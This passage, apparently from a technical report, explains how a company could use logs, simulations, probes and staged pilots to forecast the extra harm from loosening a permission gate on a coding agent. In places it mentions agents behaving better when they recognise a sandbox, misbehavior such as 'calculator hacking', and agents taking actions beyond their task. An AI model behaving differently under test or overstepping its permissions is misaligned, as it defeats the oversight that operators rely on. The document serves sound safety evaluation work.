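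Forecasts still depend on the choice of starting points. For the typical kind of misbehavior, rates varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest using the most recent conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used much older ones from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were usually within a factor of about three of the true rate, but errors were about 37 times larger for the misbehavior most closely linked to agents than for other kinds. A company that used another organisation's chat logs would therefore learn little about its own coding agent.

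Realistic starting points also make a test harder for the model to recognise, which matters for a safeguard because an agent that recognises a sandbox may behave better there than in production. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost all of those from conventional evaluations.

### Simulating an agent's tools

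Replies in a chat can stand alone, but an agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and services. Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, its coding agent. They did not let the new model act on live systems, since it could have caused the very harm they wanted to forecast. Instead, GPT-5.4 played the part of the tools, with access to:

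- the original session, so that an identical call could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only connections to network services

They then showed another copy of GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one, and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

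That test measures whether a simulation looks real to a language model, but a convincing simulation can still be wrong about whether a command would have deleted anything. In a more relevant check, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own Codex sessions and got misbehavior rates similar to the real ones. They also forecast rates for GPT-5.5, but they don't report how those forecasts compared with the rates in its later use.

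The resources are less helpful for blocked calls. The original session has no result to copy, because the call never ran. A read-only connection can show what is in a production table but not what would break if the agent deleted it. The copied code is more useful, as long as the harm would occur inside it.

### From a new model to a looser gate

Deployment Simulation forecasts the effects of changing the model. The coding company would have to adapt the method because it wants to keep its model and change the gate.

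The company would start from the blocked calls. It makes more sense to simulate the whole band than a random sample of logged calls, because a sample of 100,000 would contain only about 1,200 calls from the band, about 12 of them harmful. The simulation would also have to continue for several steps under the new gate. Williams and colleagues generated one reply per conversation and found no clear benefit from simulating more, but a released call can change files or expose credentials that the agent uses later. The grader would have to judge what those steps did as well as what the agent wrote.

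Assuming that the previous rate will continue doesn't help here, although Deployment Simulation struggled to beat that method. No band calls run under the present gate, so their rate of harm is zero.

The company can still test its sandbox before loosening anything. It could rerun a sample of calls that scored 0.80 or less and compare the results with what happened in production. That would reveal general faults, such as a missing service, but would not show whether the sandbox gives the right results for riskier calls. To check those, the company could release a few band calls at random and rerun them in the sandbox. It could then use the simulated outcomes as the model in a doubly robust estimate and calculate the correction from the released calls.

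OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. For unknown kinds of misbehavior, the lowest detectable rate was about 0.003%, assuming the automated search would notice anything that occurred at least ten times in the sample of about 700,000 conversations. There is little evidence for that assumption. The search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but the researchers knew of no other important new kind of misbehavior in the ChatGPT traffic.

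The company's ceiling is one extra harm in 4,000 calls, well above this limit. Simulating the entire band also gives a tighter limit on more severe harms. If none of the 12,000 calls causes one, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3 per million logged calls, whereas 600 harmless releases would give a limit of 60 per million. The lower limit holds only if the simulation would have reproduced a severe harm.

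### Choosing where to run probes

If each simulation or supervised trial is expensive, the company has to choose which ones to run. In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (October 2026), Zhenghan Li, Xuan Bi and Jie Ding propose combining a fixed log with a limited number of new episodes, called probes. Their method aims the probes at situations that the target policy often reaches but the log rarely contains.

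The method measures the mismatch between the data and the target policy as

Ψ(q) = Σ d₁(s, a)² / q(s, a)

Here d₁(s, a) is the share of the target policy's steps in which it takes action a in state s, and q(s, a) is the corresponding share in the log and probes combined. Ψ has its smallest value, 1, when the two shares match for every state and action. If the target policy takes an action that the data never contain, Ψ is infinite. The paper proves that, if the estimated shares are accurate enough, the mean squared error is at most a constant times Ψ divided by the number of episodes.

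In the running example, allowed band calls make up 1.2% of what the looser gate would do and none of the old log, so Ψ is infinite. With a 5% release, they make up 0.06% of the log, and

Ψ = 0.988 + 0.012² / 0.0006 = 1.228

The effective sample size was 98.8% before the releases and 81% (1/1.228) after them. Unlike the effective sample size, Ψ also accounts for what the target policy would do, so it reveals the gap.

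The analyst can't start a probe in just any state, because an agent has to obtain a credential, for example, before it can misuse it. The method therefore adds a flow constraint, which requires visits to each state to equal the episodes that start there plus arrivals from other states (with later steps discounted). In each round, the method estimates how the environment responds and where the target policy would go, chooses the probe policy that minimises Ψ under the constraint, runs some probes, and updates its estimates. It then reweights the log and all the probes together to produce the final estimate. A company with saved states could avoid part of the constraint by starting probes just before a blocked call.

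The researchers compared this with random probes and with running the target policy. The table shows one setting from each of their three tests. The errors are mean squared errors for the first two tests and typical errors, multiplied by 100, for driving.

| Test | Logged episodes | Probes | Log alone | Random probes | Target policy | Designed probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid maze | 100 | 5 | 8.81 | 8.49 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
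| Simulated moon landing | 1,000 | 50 | 120.7 | 162.3 | 74.9 | 28.1 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 50 | 3.82 | 3.14 | 2.34 | 1.13 |

The driving test used a simulator with recorded traffic from Waymo's public dataset. Human drivers produced the log, and the target policy was a driving program the researchers had trained. In one of the seven driving settings, with 500 logged episodes and 100 probes, running the target policy did slightly better than the designed probes (1.55 against 1.72). In the maze, the advantage almost vanished with 200 probes.

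For a gate, the first gap is the band, which can be identified without any optimisation. The method could be more useful for finding later gaps, such as states that an agent reaches only after a released call. But it minimises estimation error without limiting harm. It sends probes to places the current policy avoids, possibly for good reason, so a company should run them in a sandbox or add a limit on expected harm.

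### Learned models of the environment

Sometimes the analyst can't rebuild the environment and has only the logs. Liu and colleagues train a model on logged episodes to imitate the environment's responses to an agent. At each step, the agent reads a simulated observation and chooses an action, and the model generates the next observation. The model uses diffusion, which turns random noise into an observation through many small corrections. Diffusion produces the whole observation together, whereas a language model writes it piece by piece, so an early mistake can spoil the rest. The model also predicts rewards and when the episode ends. Averaging the total reward over many simulated episodes estimates the policy's value, so this is a form of the direct method.

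They tested the model on question answering, simulated science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. Most tests ranked five versions of an agent that differed in the share of actions they took at random, from none to all. Across six set-ups, the average rank correlation with the true order was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.48 for the best conventional method. With only five versions to rank, the results are very uncertain, and the 95% interval for the weakest set-up ran from −0.91 to 1.00.

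The coding company already expects the looser gate to do more harm, so a good ranking doesn't help it much. The company needs to know how much more harm, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether their estimates of absolute values were accurate.

Their model also steers each simulated observation towards situations that fit the agent's likely later actions. Removing this steering cut the rank correlation in the shopping test from 0.90 to 0.30. But a real server's response doesn't depend on what the agent will do next, so the steering could distort an estimate of harm. A model trained on a strict gate's log also has no examples of the results of band calls.

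Liu and colleagues suggest ranking policies offline, then using a small number of real runs to test the best candidates or those hardest to tell apart. The coding company could similarly use a learned model to pick out kinds of band call that look risky or uncertain, then measure their harm rates in a sandbox.

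## When people, agents and traffic change with the rule

Every estimate so far starts from calls that the agent proposed under the present gate, and assumes that the looser gate would meet similar calls with similar consequences. Suppose instead that users notice the agent can now finish riskier jobs, and give it more of them. The band grows by half, from 12,000 calls to 18,000, and the share that would do harm doubles from 1% to 2%. The 120 expected harms become

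12,000 × 1.5 × 0.01 × 2 = 360

This is well above both the ceiling of 250 and the 95% upper bound of 237. The upper bound accounts only for chance in which of the old band calls ran. More data from the old log would bring the bound closer to the forecast of 120, so the company would become more confident in a figure that is a third of the true one.

The total also depends on how users respond. If only the 6,000 new calls had the doubled harm rate, it would be 240, just within the ceiling. Releasing a random 5% of blocked calls probably wouldn't reveal either response, because users whose risky requests still fail 19 times out of 20 have little reason to send more.

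### What can change, and what the log shows

A policy's harm rate depends on how often each context comes up (D), what the policy does in it (π) and how much harm follows (h). Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, call a change in D covariate shift and a change in h concept drift. Loosening a gate can cause both and can also change the agent's part of π.

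| What changes | Part of the formula | What the log could show |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of tasks drifts | D | how much the mix moved from month to month |
| Users send riskier work | D | whether requests changed after earlier changes to the gate |
| Attackers learn the new limit | D | whether hostile inputs became more common after earlier changes |
| Reviewers pay less attention | π | approval rates, time per decision, answers to planted test cases |
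| The agent knows the rule | π | behavior with and without the rule in the prompt, if the company logged both |
| The company updates the model | π, and D for later calls | how earlier updates changed the number and kind of band calls |

A company that has never changed its gate has no evidence for the second and third rows. It can and should test the fifth row in a sandbox, because a gate in the AGENT-RISK experiments ended more episodes when the prompt mentioned the gate.

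Reviewers matter when an operator relies on them to catch what a looser rule lets through. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) randomly assigned people to different permission systems and showed them actions that went beyond the agent's task. People approved 40% of these actions with a human-in-the-loop system, 46% in an automatic mode and 67% when they had written their own permission policy. The comparison was exploratory, but a rise from 40% to 67% would increase the number of dangerous actions that reviewers approve by about two-thirds, even if the agent proposed the same actions as before.

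Users also become less attentive over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the problem was automatic approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites evidence from Anthropic that experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often, so operators should log interruptions as well as approvals.

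### Reweighting for a known change in task mix

If the task mix is the only thing that changes, and the company knows the new mix, it can multiply each case's weight by D_new(x) / D_old(x). Suppose the band contains 8,000 file edits, 20 of them harmful, and 4,000 database commands, 100 of them harmful. If a new team doubles the number of database commands, the forecast rises from 120 harmful calls to 20 + 200 = 220. The standard error rises from 48 to about 89, because each harmful database command released at 5% now represents 40 calls instead of 20.

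The company can measure this shift by counting blocked database commands, without letting any run. But the method assumes that the harm rate within each category stays the same, so the choice of categories can determine the estimate. If the old teams mostly used test databases and the new team uses production databases, a single category for database commands would hide the most important change. The method also can't assign a weight to a kind of task that never appeared in the old log.

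### Reweighting old ratings for a new model

A model update changes the agent's outputs in ways that simple categories may miss. The method that Xiang and colleagues published in 2026, OTROPE, uses human ratings of an old model's responses to evaluate a new model whose responses nobody has rated:

1. An AI judge scores both sets of responses.
2. An embedding model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
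3. Optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move one set of points onto another, gives the old responses weights that make them resemble the new ones as closely as possible.
4. The estimate is the judge's average score for the new responses, plus the weighted average of its errors on the old ones.

This has the same structure as a doubly robust estimator, but the weights come from distances between texts, so the analyst needs no propensities.

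One test used votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people would prefer GPT-4's responses to those of other models. With several small judges voting, OTROPE's average error was 0.029, compared with 0.130 for a doubly robust estimator and 0.153 for a single much larger judge. OTROPE's advantage was less certain on another benchmark, RewardBench 2. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its error was 0.088, with a standard deviation of 0.083 across ten runs, compared with 0.122 for the best competing method. When the researchers replaced the embeddings with simple word frequencies, the doubly robust estimator did better in one of four comparisons and tied in another.

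OTROPE gives an estimate, not a worst-case bound, although the R stands for "robust". It measures the size of the shift from the two sets of responses, so nobody has to choose it. But it assumes that the prompts haven't changed, that some old responses lie near every kind of new one, and that the judge makes similar errors on similar texts. The last assumption is doubtful for tool calls, because a command that deletes a test table can look almost identical to one that deletes a production table. The guaranteed error also shrinks slowly with more data. If the texts vary in ten independent ways, halving it takes about 1,000 times as many ratings. OTROPE covers only single replies, so it would miss harm that builds up over an agent's later steps.

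### The worst case within a chosen distance

When the company doesn't know how its traffic will change, it can calculate the worst harm rate among all distributions within a certain distance of the log. This is distributionally robust evaluation. Blanchet and colleagues measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence and call the limit δ. For band calls that either do harm or don't, the worst-case harm rate q′ is the largest value for which

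q′ ln(q′ / q) + (1 − q′) ln((1 − q′) / (1 − q)) ≤ δ

Here q is the harm rate in the log. If q is exactly 1% and the band stays at 12,000 calls, the results are:

| δ | Worst-case extra harms per million calls |
|---|---|
| 0 | 120 |
| 0.001 | 177 |
| 0.0045 | 250 |
| 0.01 | 324 |
| 0.05 | 661 |
| 0.2 | 1,465 |

The decision therefore depends on whether δ is above or below 0.0045. Blanchet and colleagues describe choosing δ as "more a managerial decision rather than a scientific procedure," but they suggest estimating it from past differences between environments. They took records of 180,002 Michigan voters in 101 cities, repeatedly compared a random fifth of the cities with the rest, and found that about 90% of the differences were below 0.2. A δ of 0.2 would be far too large for the gate, but there is no reason to expect tool calls to vary by about as much as voters.

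The coding company could compare its own months or teams, but would have to decide which calls to include. A doubling of the harm rate is a shift of about 0.004 when measured over the band, while even the tripling from 120 to 360 harms is a shift of only 0.00016 when measured over all one million calls. A radius that looks small for ordinary traffic can therefore allow a large change in rare harms.

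A worst case based on this divergence also can't include any kind of harm absent from the log. If none of the 600 released calls caused harm, the worst-case estimate would be zero at every δ.

In their 2020 paper on reliable off-policy evaluation, Wang and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance instead, which does allow for unseen situations. They point out that the allowance for a changed environment, unlike the one for sampling error, can't shrink as the log grows, because the gap between past and future remains even with unlimited past data. In their experiments, they tuned the radius until the worst case fell below the true future value, which an operator doesn't know. They tested only small changes, because large ones would have made the intervals too wide to be useful.

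Lambros and Melo (2025) reach a similar conclusion about economic policy in *Welfare at Risk*. A bound from one population can be systematically overoptimistic for another, and a robust bound restores the guarantee only when its radius matches the shift. Restricting what may change can keep the range from becoming absurdly wide. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) does this by modelling uncertainty in particular causal relationships. The company could, for example, let the harm rate of database commands double while keeping that of file edits fixed. The forecast would then be 220, but someone would still have to justify the assumption of doubling.

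### When approvers knew something the log doesn't

A company without random releases may have a record of human approvals instead. Suppose reviewers approved 600 of the 12,000 band calls, and 6 did harm. These numbers match those from a 5% random release, but the reviewers chose which calls to approve. They may have known that a database was a disposable copy, or that a colleague had just made a backup. Statisticians call this hidden confounding, which means that information missing from the log affected both the decision and the outcome.

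Kallus and Zhou (2018) give a medical example in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*. An observational study suggested that hormone replacement therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%. In the parallel clinical trial, researchers had to stop the treatment early because patients receiving it had a dangerously high rate of the disease.

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong the hidden information would have to be to reverse a conclusion. Kallus and Zhou limit how far the true odds of a decision can differ from the odds estimated from the log. If that limit is a factor of Λ, and p is the estimated chance of approval, then the weight of an approved call is at most

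1 + Λ × (1/p − 1)

With p at 5%, this is 20 when Λ is 1 and 39 when Λ is 2. Six harmful approvals could therefore represent up to 234 harms when Λ is 2. The total could pass the ceiling once Λ exceeds about 2.1, or about 1.06 if the company uses the 95% bound on the count rather than the count itself.

The company can trust the estimate only if it believes its reviewers' private knowledge barely helped them avoid harmful calls. The better the reviewers were at avoiding those calls, the less the company can learn from their approvals about what would happen without review. If the reviewers never approved certain dangerous calls, no finite Λ is large enough. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) extends the model to allow for such cases.

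A company can't determine Λ from the log. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) says that policymakers choose it from their prior beliefs. The company could at least ask reviewers what they looked at, and start recording it. It shouldn't assume that every approval was a considered judgment, since *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver. Distributionally robust evaluation doesn't solve the problem by itself, because, as *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) notes, hidden confounding puts the centre of the robust set in the wrong place.

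Hidden knowledge biases an estimate much more when it affects many decisions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that translates easily to reviewers. Half of all sessions end in harm, whatever the reviewer approves. The reviewer has a hint about which sessions are dangerous, and approves each call with probability 59% in a safe session and 41% in a dangerous one. Among sessions with ten approvals in a row, safe ones outnumber dangerous ones 32 to 1. An analyst who used those sessions to estimate the harm rate from approving everything would get 3%, when the true rate is 50%.

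Assuming that hidden information affects only one known decision gives more useful bounds. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, hidden information affected whether doctors gave antibiotics on arrival, at a strength of 5 on a scale similar to Λ. Bounds based on this assumption could separate the better policy from the worse up to a strength of 5.6, while a simpler bound failed at 1.75. For an agent, the assumption might hold if a person approves a plan once at the start, but not if a person approves every command. Random releases avoid the problem of hidden information, provided that nobody overrides the draw.

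### When the rule changes what people do

Robust methods prepare for any shift in the data up to some size, whatever its cause. *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (2024) contrasts them with methods that model how people respond to the policy. A policy is performative if it changes the data used to judge it. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) gives the example of a spam filter whose settings change how attackers behave.

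If the analyst knows the form of the response, old data may be enough. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) proves that when responses depend linearly on a classifier's output, data from before deployment can give an unbiased estimate of the risk afterwards. For the gate, the simplest form is a growth factor, which is actual harm divided by the harm expected with no response. The company multiplies its 95% bound by the largest factor it considers plausible, and approves the gate if the result is at most 250.

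| Growth factor allowed | Most harms permitted in 600 releases | Chance of approval if harm without a response is 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 61% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 15% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25% |

The shift at the start of this section corresponds to a factor of 3. A company will almost never approve this gate if it allows for that shift, but will approve it more often than not if it assumes no response. The company can't tell from the old log which row to use.

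Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, loosen a threshold in steps. At each step they add up the measured harm, a margin for sampling error and a "performativity guard", which is a constant τ times the size of the step. They loosen the threshold as far as this total allows, collect new data and repeat. The new data already include people's response to the last step, so the guard has to cover only their response to the next step rather than to the whole change.

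In the running example, the response added 240 harms over a rise of 0.10 in the threshold, or 24 for each 0.01. Suppose that 240 of the 600 released calls scored 0.84 or less, and that 2 of them did harm. The upper bound for that part of the band is 126 extra harms, and the guard is 4 × 24 = 96. The total of 222 is within the ceiling, so the company could move to 0.84. Moving straight to 0.90 would give 237 + 240 = 477. (Li and colleagues also divide the permitted chance of error among the steps, which would raise these bounds somewhat.)

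The procedure provably stays within the limit at every step, with the stated probability, as long as τ is at least as large as people's true sensitivity to the threshold. That sensitivity is usually unknown, so the paper recommends choosing τ from knowledge of the field. If τ is too large for the amount of data, the procedure never leaves its safe starting point.

The experiment used real credit records with simulated applicants, who lowered their apparent risk by 0.3 whenever this would get them approved automatically. The procedure kept errors within a 30% limit when τ was large enough, and for some smaller values. However, the applicants responded immediately and in a known way, and the limit was over 1,000 times higher than the coding company's.

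### Loosening in stages

The company can check its forecast by first giving the looser gate to a small random share of users and keeping the others at the threshold of 0.80 for comparison. It should randomise by user instead of by call, because people respond to what the agent can reliably do for them. Seasonal drift in the task mix would affect both groups, whereas a response to the new rule should appear mainly in the group with the looser gate.

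If 5% of users have the looser gate, a million calls across the company will include about 600 band calls that run, and the forecast is that 6 will cause harm. With the shift described earlier, there would be 900 band calls and 18 harms. The company could detect the shift sooner by counting band calls than by counting harms. After a tenth of the pilot, it would see about 90 band calls instead of 60, a difference of nearly four standard deviations if calls are independent.

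The company also has to fix its response to each result before it starts. One possible rule is:

| Harms in the pilot | Response | Chance if 6 are expected | Chance if 12.5 are expected (the ceiling) | Chance if 18 are expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | give the looser gate to more users | 61% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| 7 to 10 | keep the same share and collect more data | 35% | 26% | 3% |
| 11 or more | return to 0.80 | 4% | 70% | 97% |

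The company can roll back as soon as it sees the eleventh harm. It should widen the pilot only after the full million calls, unless it uses an anytime-valid bound. These chances assume that harms are independent, so they could be off if a few heavy users each cause several. A single severe harm should end the pilot whatever the count, and so should plainly dangerous behavior that hasn't yet caused a counted harm, such as Waymo's cars driving into active work zones on freeways.

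Some people may take longer to adapt to a looser safeguard than a pilot lasts. In *When Better Gets Worse*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) simulated agents whose changes looked like improvements in testing. In a simplified form of poker, 2.5% of these changes made results worse when opponents had one step to respond, but 51.7% did when opponents had eight steps. These figures come from game-playing programs and don't carry over to users of a coding agent, but a pilot that ends before people have adapted could similarly miss harm that appears later. A small pilot also gives attackers little reason to adapt, and staff who know a trial is running may watch more closely than they will later.

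Delayed harm weakens the rollback rule. If a third of harms come to light only after the pilot ends, the company would expect to see 12 of the 18, and its chance of rolling back would fall from 97% to 65%. It can wait longer before counting, or widen the pilot slowly enough that harms usually surface before each expansion. Rolling back can't recover a leaked credential, and users may keep sending the riskier work they have become used to. If the company adopts the looser gate, it could keep a small random group at the old threshold of 0.80 for several more months to help it notice changes too slow to show up in the pilot.

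## How forecasts from logs have compared with what happened

A staged pilot can show that a forecast was wrong, but only after some users have the looser safeguard. Before starting a pilot, a company can look at how accurate similar forecasts have been elsewhere. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, websites, hospitals, courts and lenders.

### Simulated tasks with known answers

In a simulation, researchers can run the target policy thousands of times to find its true value, then measure how far off each estimate was. Voloshin, Le and colleagues did this in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) for 33 estimators on eight tasks, from small mazes to an Atari driving game. They counted how often each estimator's error was within 10% of the best estimator's.

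| Estimator | Type | Near the best |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, using fitted Q evaluation | blend of the doubly robust estimator and the direct method | 30.0% |
| Fitted Q evaluation | direct method that learns to predict everything that follows an action | 23.7% |
| Weights on visited states | compares how often the two policies reach each state | 19.0% |
| Self-normalised per-decision weights | importance sampling | 4.7% |

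No estimator was the most accurate in every case, and even the leading one was well behind the best in 70% of cases. Direct methods tended to do better with small logs and unpredictable environments. Doubly robust methods did much better when the model lacked information that affected the outcome, which is a common problem with agent logs. In the driving game, where episodes lasted 1,000 steps, no direct method was clearly more accurate than assuming that the new policy would do as well as the old one. For a looser gate, this would mean assuming that loosening it causes no extra harm.

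Voloshin and colleagues also found that differences between policies can increase error more than long episodes, which are commonly believed to be its main cause. When they started from short episodes and similar policies, lengthening the episodes made the error about 10 times as large, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies made it about 100 times as large. This is a reason to propose a threshold of 0.82 before one of 0.90.

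*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) used harder tasks, mostly simulated robots, and logs without propensities. The rank correlation between estimated and true values was 0.69 when the logs covered the new policies' behavior well and 0.25 when coverage was patchier. Learned simulators and fitted Q evaluation clearly beat importance sampling on the well-covered tasks. On the tasks with patchier coverage, one version of fitted Q evaluation had the smallest errors, but importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator ranked the policies more accurately.

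The estimators also failed in different ways. When they did badly, the best learned simulator gave every policy about the same value, and another version of fitted Q evaluation severely overestimated the worst policies. The second failure is more dangerous for a safeguard because it would make the most harmful gates look acceptable.

A learned simulator published in 2024 significantly outperformed earlier methods on Fu and colleagues' benchmark, according to *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025). *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) measures both an estimator's accuracy and the risk of relying on it, using a more varied set of policies. An operator choosing between gates needs both measures, because an estimator with a small average error might still occasionally lead the operator to pick a terrible gate.

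### Two live policies on a fashion site

Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) published real logs that allow a similar test in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*. For seven days in November 2019, the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN ran two recommendation policies side by side. One chose items at random and the other favoured items that had attracted clicks. The researchers used the second policy's log, which recorded the probability of each choice, to forecast the random policy's click rate, then compared the forecast with the actual rate.

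The table gives the typical error as a percentage of the true click rate, which was 0.35% for the all-items campaign and 0.51% for the men's campaign.

| Estimator | All items, 10,000 records | All items, 300,000 | Men's, 10,000 | Men's, 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 23% | 29% | 60% | 15% |
| Importance weighting | 54% | 14% | 72% | 15% |
| Doubly robust | 34% | 14% | 73% | 12% |
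| Doubly robust with shrunken weights | 22% | 9% | 73% | 9% |

Shrinking the large weights gave the best results with 300,000 records. With 10,000 records, the direct method did best in the men's campaign, but its error was still 60%. A log of that size from the men's campaign would contain about 67 clicks, whereas the coding company has only six harmful releases.

The analyst also has to choose how strongly to shrink the weights, without knowing the true answer. In one comparison, an automatic procedure chose a setting whose error was 32% larger than the best setting tried. When the researchers swapped the two policies' roles, the same procedure picked one of the best settings. An analyst with a single log can't tell whether the procedure has chosen well.

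### Rules with a cut-off

The tested rules most like a gate are those in Li (2026), *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* Each rule scores people and treats those with the highest scores, such as the 20% of customers most likely to respond to an offer. Like a gate, it decides without any randomness.

Li compared six estimators on five datasets and found that the doubly robust one was the most stable. Replacing the true propensities with estimates worsened the results more than any other change. It raised the share of test conditions in which importance weighting failed from 6.3% to between 37% and 63%, but barely affected the doubly robust estimator.

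Poor propensity estimates also made the effective sample size less reliable as a warning sign. With exact propensities, it ranked a failing condition as riskier than a sound one about 85% of the time. With poor estimates, this fell to about 50%, the same as guessing, and then to 5%, so failing conditions almost always looked safer than sound ones. A company avoids this problem if it records the gate's release probability at the time of each decision.

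Li also warns against choosing a rule and evaluating it on the same data, which makes the estimate too optimistic. Fitting the outcome model on one part of the data and correcting it on another made this bias worse. Evaluating the rule on data not used to learn it reduced the bias by 58% to 92%.

These results come from simulated logging in which every action had at least a 2% chance of being chosen, so no weight was above 50. They don't cover a strict gate's old log, where band calls had no chance of running.

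*From Weighting to Modeling* (2026) introduces a new estimator and reports that it consistently beat its competitors across sample sizes. The result is encouraging but deserves some caution because the developers tested their own method. When Landesberg and Narayan compared methods for language models, the most accurate one generated new responses instead of reweighting old ones.

### Advertising: 39 forecasts and 39 live tests

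Companies that show ads and recommendations run many live experiments, so they can check whether their forecasts predicted the right direction of change. Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues did this in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018) for 39 experiments at the advertising company Criteo, covering a few hundred billion recommendations. For each experiment, they used the old system's log to forecast how the new system would change clicks.

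Ordinary importance weighting produced confidence intervals too wide to support any decision. Capping the weights narrowed the intervals but introduced bias. In one experiment, detecting a 1% change would have required a cap below about 100 to keep the variance low enough, but a cap above 10²³ to guarantee a small enough bias.

The researchers set the cap at 100 and tried three ways to correct the bias. The simplest assumes that the capped cases would have had the same average outcome as the rest. The second assumes this only among similar users, and the third only within each context.

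| Estimator | Correlation with the live result | Predicted improvements that were real | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped weights | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| Capped, one overall correction | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| Capped, corrected by group | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| Capped, corrected by context | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

The first method always underestimated the new system's clicks. This produced a negative correlation because the live experiments contained more improvements than failures. With only 39 experiments, neighbouring methods are hard to tell apart, though the last is clearly better than the first.

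The coding company could use the same corrections. In an earlier example, it released 10% of the lower half of the band and saw four harms, released 1% of the upper half and saw one, and estimated a total of 140. If it caps weights at 50, the single harm in the upper half counts as 50 instead of 100, and the total falls to 90. An overall correction raises the total to 120. Correcting each half separately brings it back to 140, because the upper half's estimate then uses only that half's harm rate.

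Gilotte and colleagues consider missed improvements much worse than false alarms, because a live test soon exposes a bad system but nobody tests a good system that the forecast rejected. For an operator loosening a safeguard, false alarms are the greater concern, and even with the best estimator, 44% of the predicted improvements were not real. The usual direction of the error also matters more to the operator, because capping makes a new advertising system look worse than it is but makes a looser gate look safer than it is.

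### Playlists: errors as large as the differences

In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Slate Recommendations with Sequential Reward Interactions*, McInerney, Brost and colleagues (2020) compared forecasts with a six-week live test on a large music-streaming service. About four million users heard playlists ordered in one of four ways: at random, with popular tracks first, by personal taste, or by similarity to the previous track.

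A playlist resembles an agent's session in that one outcome affects the next. Listeners skipped 78% of tracks that followed a skip and 21% of those that didn't, compared with 41% overall. Weighting whole playlists accounts for this, but the tracks' weights are multiplied together, which makes the estimate less steady. Weighting each track separately avoids that but ignores the connection between tracks. McInerney and colleagues' method includes earlier tracks only as far back as the effective sample size allows.

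| | Unskipped tracks in the first ten | Listening time per session |
|---|---|---|
| Largest live difference between any two shuffles | 0.23 | 36 seconds |
| Typical error, whole playlists | 1.89 | 303 seconds |
| Typical error, separate tracks | 0.26 | 63 seconds |
| Typical error, their method | 0.19 | 43 seconds |

An error of 0.19 is small relative to the average of about six unskipped tracks, but it is nearly as large as the biggest difference between the shuffles. For listening time, the error is larger than any difference between the shuffles. These figures used the log from the random shuffle. With the log from the popularity-based shuffle, the new method's error for unskipped tracks doubled to 0.39. Increasing the log from about 50,000 sessions to five million didn't noticeably improve the method that weighted tracks separately, so its remaining error was probably bias.

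A forecast can still rank policies correctly if it is wrong about all of them in the same way. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, point out that offline estimates share the same data, so their errors tend to be correlated and partly cancel when policies are compared. The coding company already benefits from this outside the band, but inside the band there are no shared errors to cancel.

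### Why websites still run live tests

*On the Value of Bandit Feedback for Offline Recommender System Evaluation* (2019) is more favourable, concluding that clipped importance weights can accurately reflect live performance when properly tuned. Criteo's results partly support this, since better corrections made its forecasts much more useful. But the Open Bandit results show how hard it is to tune an estimator without already knowing the value it is meant to estimate.

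The most encouraging result for a gate is still Bottou and colleagues' accurate forecast for Bing. Lowering the minimum score for ads at the top of the page was a true loosening, because it let through ads that the old rule would have held back. But the change was small, and Bing had already randomised the minimum over a range that included the new setting.

Outsiders can rarely check a company's report that its forecast was accurate. Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, note that independent researchers can't verify live results because commercial systems are proprietary. Companies may also be more likely to publish forecasts that proved accurate.

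Live tests remain the standard for final decisions, and researchers now use off-policy methods to make them more precise. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) reweights data from both groups in a live test, which substantially reduces the error when the two policies are similar. When the policies have no useful overlap, the method is the same as the ordinary comparison of averages.

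### Hospital records and the patients who matched

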